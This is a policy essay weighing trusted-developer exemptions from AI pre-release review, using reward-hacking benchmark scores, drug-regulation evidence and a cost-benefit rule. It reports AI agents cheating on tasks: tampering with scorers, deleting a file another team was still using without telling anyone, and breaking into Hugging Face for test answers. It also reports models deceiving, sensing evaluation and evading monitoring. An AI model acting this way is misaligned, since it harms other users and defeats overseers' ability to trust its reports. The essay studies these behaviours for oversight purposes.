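A benchmark that covers many developers tests the assumption more directly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing start-up Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes one for reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a good result. It runs AI agents through 25 ordinary work scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

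These are the scores of eight of the 20 models. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
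| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A regulator who knew only that a model came from Google could not have predicted whether it would cheat in 8% of runs or in 63%. The comparison is rough, because "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models and version 3.8 belongs to an older generation. The gap may be due to size, to better training since then, or to both. Hydrogen and Neon belong to the same generation, and Gray Swan's reports on them are dated six days apart, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Those two may also differ in size. But size matters little for a trusted-developer exemption, because the exemption would cover all of a company's models, small and large.

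The test also has only 25 scenarios. Each counts for 4% of the score, so Neon could have reached 8% by always cheating in two scenarios and never in the others. A different set of scenarios might change the order of Neon and the Claude models. It would be much less likely to bring Flash's score close to theirs, because Flash's score means it cheated at least once in 16 or more of the scenarios.

The results also contain the best evidence for the assumption. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol are only 0.3 percentage points apart. So a regulator can infer something about a model from its developer's other models, at least those trained at around the same time.

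A developer's record is a poorer guide over time. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, a striking case of reward hacking. In November, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in the ranking. A prediction based on the company's July record would have been too pessimistic, and a good record could go out of date just as fast.

A low score may not carry over to other kinds of work either. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

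Working in a group can change a model's behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate was 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer's clean record with agents that work alone may therefore not hold when a customer runs the same model in a team.

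Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that safety reviewers should care about even minor offences, such as deleting someone's file. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety, because a model can be dangerous without cheating at ordinary office work.

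### The successor that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

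This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal procedure works, because its tests caught the problem before the public had the model and the company gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. It is also a reason not to assume that a new model is as safe as its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra failed even though it came from a leading developer with years of experience and many released models. If OpenAI had skipped those tests because its earlier models had passed, it would probably have released the model.

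The public can't tell from one shelved model how often the procedure works. OpenAI can announce that it held a model back, but if it wrongly approves one, outsiders may find out only after an accident. OpenAI also held this model back about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Although GPT-6.1 Astra had failed OpenAI's tests, its successor has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking, which is based on a related test. However, the cheating benchmark covers only part of what reportedly went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the score does not prove that OpenAI fixed the deception.

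Another model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against it. Resisting a hostile user and staying within an assigned task are different skills, and a developer can teach one well but struggle with the other. A regulator that wanted to reward a good record would have to keep a separate record for each danger.

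### How long would a good record have to be?

Suppose each new model from a developer has a one-in-five chance of a serious fault. The developer would still produce five sound models in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and ten in a row about 11% of the time. Even a record of ten sound releases could therefore come from a developer whose models are too risky to exempt.

To be 95% confident that the chance of a serious fault is below one in 20, a regulator would need to see 59 models in a row without such a fault. The FAA can gather that much evidence from Boeing's production line within a few weeks. By contrast, Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models from all developers combined.

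The calculation also favors the developer, because it assumes the risk stays the same from one model to the next and that somebody notices every fault. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a fault that did little harm in the last model could do a lot in the next.

A developer's good record is better evidence about the company than about its next model. Officials who have checked ten of a developer's reports against their own tests, and found them accurate each time, have a decent reason to believe the eleventh. They could ask for less paperwork about its procedures, or let it send some documents late, as the EU does for companies acting in good faith. This kind of relief depends on the developer's honesty, which the record has measured, whereas an exemption from testing would depend on how the new model behaves, which the record doesn't cover.

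### What METR found in Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out in detail why experience with earlier models should count. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2, and argues that these models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it works towards something its developer would object to.

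Part of the argument, as the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, is that Anthropic trained its earlier and newer models in similar ways, so they should behave similarly. The company would have detected severe misalignment across many situations in the earlier models, and it has not, so the newer models are probably free of it too. Anthropic made a related argument in 2025, when it claimed that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

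Both premises could be false. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case similar training would not guarantee similar behaviour. The claim about detection holds only if a model cannot hide what it is doing. Mowshowitz accepts part of the argument but suspects that Anthropic relies too heavily on its past experience. The blog post adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during the British exercise when it published the report.

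METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. It based this mainly on its view that the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

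The case for a trusted-developer exemption depends heavily on why the developer's earlier models were safe. If they were safe because the developer's training works, the next model may well be safe too. But if they were simply too weak to cause a catastrophe, the record becomes less relevant with each improvement. An official cannot tell which explanation is correct from a clean record alone.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of how a model evaded monitoring could help others do the same. But a regulator that relied on the published self-assessment would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did after reading the full one.

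Anthropic was open about its conclusion. The Next Web notes that it had raised its own risk estimate from very low in February to low in August, which a company mainly interested in looking safe would have avoided. The weakness is in the evidence outsiders can see, and it persisted when METR got much more access for another assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

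A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An honest developer judging whether it has crossed a threshold may still reach a different conclusion from an outsider with the same documents. The EU's relief for similar models also depends on this kind of judgement, though officials at least receive the developer's reasons.

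METR depended on Anthropic for access and had to leave out what the company wanted to keep secret. A government agency could get the same material if the law required developers to hand it over, and could keep it confidential while retaining the right to act on it. The agency would also have to run its own tests, because the documents can't describe faults that the developer has missed.

### Models that suspect a test

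Government tests have their own weakness. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's researchers conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

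A model that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour, in which case a good result shows only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Boeing, similarly, knew in which weeks the FAA was comparing its work. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test with those in which it didn't. But if the model raised it in 96% of runs, a test with 500 runs would leave only 20 in the second group. Even in some of those 20, the model might have treated the situation as a test without writing that down.

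Anthropic has tried to measure this with tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reviewer needs that information to decide how much to discount a good score.

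The same uncertainty affects a developer's record. XenoSpectrum reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the British incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. If awareness explains the improvement, a developer's record could keep improving while its models became no safer in ordinary use. Before counting past test results in a developer's favour, reviewers would have to compare them with how those models behaved after release, when they were not being tested.

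## What delay costs and what review prevents

A developer's record can change a regulator's estimate of how likely its next model is to have a serious fault. Whether a low estimate justifies skipping the review also depends on how much damage a fault would do, how good the review is at catching it, and what people lose while they wait. A simple decision rule combines these. Review is worth its delay when

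p × q × H > v × d

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average, and the right side is the loss caused by waiting. Both need the same unit, such as dollars or years of life.

- p is the chance that the model still has a serious defect after the developer's own tests.
- q is the chance that review finds the defect and that the developer then fixes it or holds the model back. A review that finds every defect but leads to no repairs has a q of zero.
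- H is the harm avoided. If the developer would have noticed and repaired the defect a week after launch anyway, H covers only the damage done in that week.
- v is the value that users and the developer together lose per day of delay. It is usually less than the new model's sales, because customers can keep using an older model or a competitor's.
- d is the number of days that review adds. Days that the developer would have spent on its own tests don't count.

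### A worked example

Suppose v is 2, d is 30, q is 0.5 and H is 10,000, all invented round numbers. If one unit is $1 million, each day of delay costs $2 million and a serious defect would do $10 billion of harm. The delay costs 2 × 30 = 60 units, and review prevents an average of p × 0.5 × 10,000 = p × 5,000 units of harm. The two are equal when p is 60 ÷ 5,000, or 1.2%.

A regulator believes that developer A's models have a 1% chance of a serious defect and developer B's a 2% chance. Reviewing A's next model would prevent 50 units of expected harm, but the delay would lose 60 units of benefit, so the regulator gives A a trusted-developer exemption. Reviewing B's would prevent 100 units of expected harm for the same loss, so B has to wait for review.

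A small error in estimating p reverses the decision. If A's true figure is 1.3%, review would have prevented 65 units and the exemption was a mistake. No regulator can measure p that precisely. A regulator that initially thought a developer was equally likely to be at 1% or 2% would, after ten clean releases, be only 53% sure that the figure was 1%. Even that assumes the developer's record predicts the safety of its next model, and it is only a weak predictor.

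Wrongly exempting a developer at 1.3%, just above the threshold, loses only 5 units. Among larger errors, wrong exemptions can lose far more than unnecessary reviews. Reviewing a perfectly safe developer wastes 60 units, while exempting one whose true figure is 10% loses 440. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that a developer is at 0.5% but sees a 10% chance that it is at 10%. The average is 1.45%, so the regulator should review the model, even though this developer is probably safer than A.

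Changing the other numbers moves the threshold as follows:

| Change to the example | Threshold for p | Developer A, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | Exempt |
| Each day of delay costs 4 instead of 2 | 2.4% | Exempt |
| Review takes 15 days and catches just as much | 0.6% | Reviewed |
| Review takes 15 days and catches half as much | 1.2% | Exempt |
| Harm of 1,000, roughly where California's definition of a catastrophe starts | 12% | Exempt |
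| Harm of 100,000 | 0.12% | Reviewed |

Officials can count the days of delay and make a reasonable estimate of a launch's value, but two sensible people could disagree about H by a factor of 100. A developer's good record might halve p, so the decision will often depend more on how bad the regulator thinks an accident could be than on how far it trusts the developer. The table also suggests an alternative to exemptions, which is to make the review faster without making it worse.

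### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 100. That is reasonable for damage that people can repair or insure against, but less so for an epidemic. A cautious regulator would wait somewhat longer than the rule recommends, because officials can end a delay at any time but can't undo mass deaths. However, delay can also do permanent harm, for example if criminals break into a hospital's computer systems through a flaw that the delayed model would have found.

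Open weights can greatly increase H. Suppose a defect does 100 units of harm a day. If the developer withdraws the model after 20 days, the total is 2,000 and, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for review is 6%. If anyone can download the weights and people misuse them for 500 days, the total is 50,000 and the threshold falls to 0.24%. On this reasoning, open releases need review more than closed ones, yet the US framework reportedly leaves them out.

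Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly hold back one sound model in ten for another 30 days, the average cost of review rises by about 6 units and the threshold by about a tenth of a percentage point. Those increases are small, but a false alarm can also lead to an unnecessary repair, whose drawbacks last after the delay ends. Fable 5's new classifier, which blocks some harmless requests, may be such a repair if the method Amazon found was as ordinary as Anthropic says.

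If selected organisations can use the model during the review to repair their own systems, and this is worth half a unit a day, the net loss from waiting falls from 60 units to 45. The threshold then falls to 0.9%, so developer A's model should be reviewed after all. This benefit disappears if nobody outside the government has the model during those 30 days.

Finally, if another company releases a model with the same dangerous ability in the same week, holding this one back prevents much less harm. Users also lose less from the delay, because they can switch to the rival's model. The rival's release therefore weakens the case for delay only if it reduces the harm prevented by more than it reduces the loss to users.

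### What faster drug review was worth

The best measurements of this trade-off come from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on their applications by set deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the value of the faster decisions in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, using data on US drug sales, review times and which drugs later left the market.

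They estimate that manufacturers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, together equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. They also estimate that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They call this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the act and assumes that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Even with this upper bound, the gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

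The margin looks thinner in a related working paper by Philipson and Sun, who estimated a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The net benefit would be $1.4 billion at the lowest gain and the highest cost.

The estimate of harm is also unreliable, because it relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies report to the FDA, and many go unreported. Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, shows how much this can matter. David Graham and colleagues compared patients of the Californian health provider Kaiser Permanente who took Vioxx with patients who took similar drugs, and estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US, 44% of them fatal. The lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost only ten years of life, the total loss was 390,000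 years, more than the highest estimate of what faster review had saved.

An FDA official dismissed those deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. The example therefore does not prove that the act did more harm than good, but it shows that one very large error can outweigh the gains from years of faster decisions, and that a regulator that has not yet made such an error may think its policy is working well.

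The act is somewhat encouraging for AI regulators because it shortened reviews without exempting any company. The fees gave the FDA more money for reviewers, so it could decide sooner (a lower d in the rule) without necessarily checking less (a lower q).

### Approvals just before a deadline

Target times can also lead reviewers to rush. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA drug approvals bunched up shortly before the agency's deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on the market than drugs approved at other times.

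Other researchers dispute this. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues contains clear data errors and omits obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple had already challenged the original paper in 2008.

A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), avoids part of the problem by looking at deadlines that aren't set by law. It covers thousands of drug approvals from the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.6% of them in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. This pattern suggests that officials were trying to finish pending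 applications before these dates.

Drugs from these busy periods had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The difference remained after adjusting for disease, market size and priority status. Drugs from December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach tired reviewers.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cost 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year. They don't conclude that faster approval is bad overall, because they could not observe how many patients the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too strict, a little haste might do good, but there is no good reason to be less strict only in December. Among other changes, they propose putting some drugs from busy periods through a second review before final approval.

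AI reviews also have deadlines, and a small team of testers may have several models due at once. Exemptions for trusted developers would free some of the team's time. Retesting rushed models later would also help, though it would come too late for models whose weights had already been openly released.

### Why withdrawal rates do not give p

Data on drug withdrawals seem to offer a real figure for p. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, Canada later withdrew 4.2% of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, and the percentage did not change over the period. For the US, the paper cites 2.9%, or 16 of 548 drugs.

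These rates describe drugs that had already passed review, so they correspond to p × (1 − q), not p. If Canada's reviewers caught half of all serious defects, about 8.4% of drugs had a serious defect before review. If they caught nine out of ten, the figure was 42%. The same withdrawal rate could therefore come from a fairly safe industry with a mediocre regulator or a dangerous industry with a very good one. A regulator deciding whether to exempt an AI developer would face the same problem, because if all of the developer's past models went through review, their good behaviour might be due to the review.

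Withdrawals are only the worst cases. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Drugs approved through accelerated procedures were 3.5 times as likely to get one. Speed may not be the only reason, since regulators use these procedures for drugs that treat serious illnesses and accept more limited evidence for them.

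Many of these problems took years to appear, and half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Developers replace most AI models within months, which limits the damage from a slow-acting defect but also gives regulators little time to learn from it.

### What delays have cost AI developers

Comparable estimates for AI are scarce, and the available figures concern developers more than users. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). A company can keep selling its older models while a new one is under review. If the delay cost Anthropic a twentieth of its revenue, v in the worked example would be 4.5 and the threshold for p would be 2.7%. If the delay stopped all of its sales, v would be 90 and the threshold would rise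 to 54%, so review would be worth the wait only if the model was more likely than not to be defective.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is the nearest thing to a test of what delay costs a developer. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares a forecaster's expectations before the government's order with those six days after it. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. One reason is that the order did not cover the models behind Anthropic's fast-growing programming product.

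But the risk of a bad outcome grew. The forecaster's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the estimated chance of it going public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the order, the pessimistic valuation recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast in June.

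This is one forecaster's model, and it covers a sudden shutdown of products already on sale, which customers probably resent more than a late launch. It still suggests that the interruption itself cost Anthropic little and that investors worried more about a repeat. Anthropic seems to share that worry. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns in its share prospectus that similar government action could cause "significant reputational harm". The article ties the company's warning about "material revenue losses" to the federal government's decision in February to stop using its models, not to the June suspension.

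If so, a predictable 30-day review might cost a developer less than a shorter one that could begin at any time. Users' losses, which FutureSearch does not estimate, may well be the larger part of v. At the top of the range for medicines, consumers gained more from faster review ($20 billion) than manufacturers did ($11 billion).

### Less time for testing

OpenAI has cut the time it gives testers before a release, from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to days for o3 in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

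Outside evaluators have also had little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, rather than the 20 business days in the EU's code. With three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

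The lost time probably reduces q. GPT-4's testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of work, according to a source quoted by Windows Central. A 30-day review at the same pace would have missed them. But time is only a rough measure of effort, since automated attacks can now do in a week what took people months. Charnock and colleagues point out that a long review also has a weakness, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing.

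It is harder to show that competition caused the cuts. The evidence from OpenAI is a comparison of two models and statements from anonymous insiders. Industry insiders also told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety, but that is their opinion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites game-theory models in which competition leads developers to evaluate less, but cautions that liability and the commercial value of reliable products can offset the pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra this autumn even though its competitors were as close as ever, which supports that caution.

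Developers treat competition as an obstacle to slowing down. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, but their proposals depended on cooperation and to some extent on regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

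Under the decision rule, a developer that waits alone counts the customers it loses to rivals as part of v. Most of this is not a loss to society, because those customers get a similar product from someone else. The developer will therefore test for less time than would be best for everyone. A review that delays all the leading companies equally removes much of this private loss. Exempting one trusted developer would restore some of it, because that company could win customers from its competitors while they waited for their reviews.
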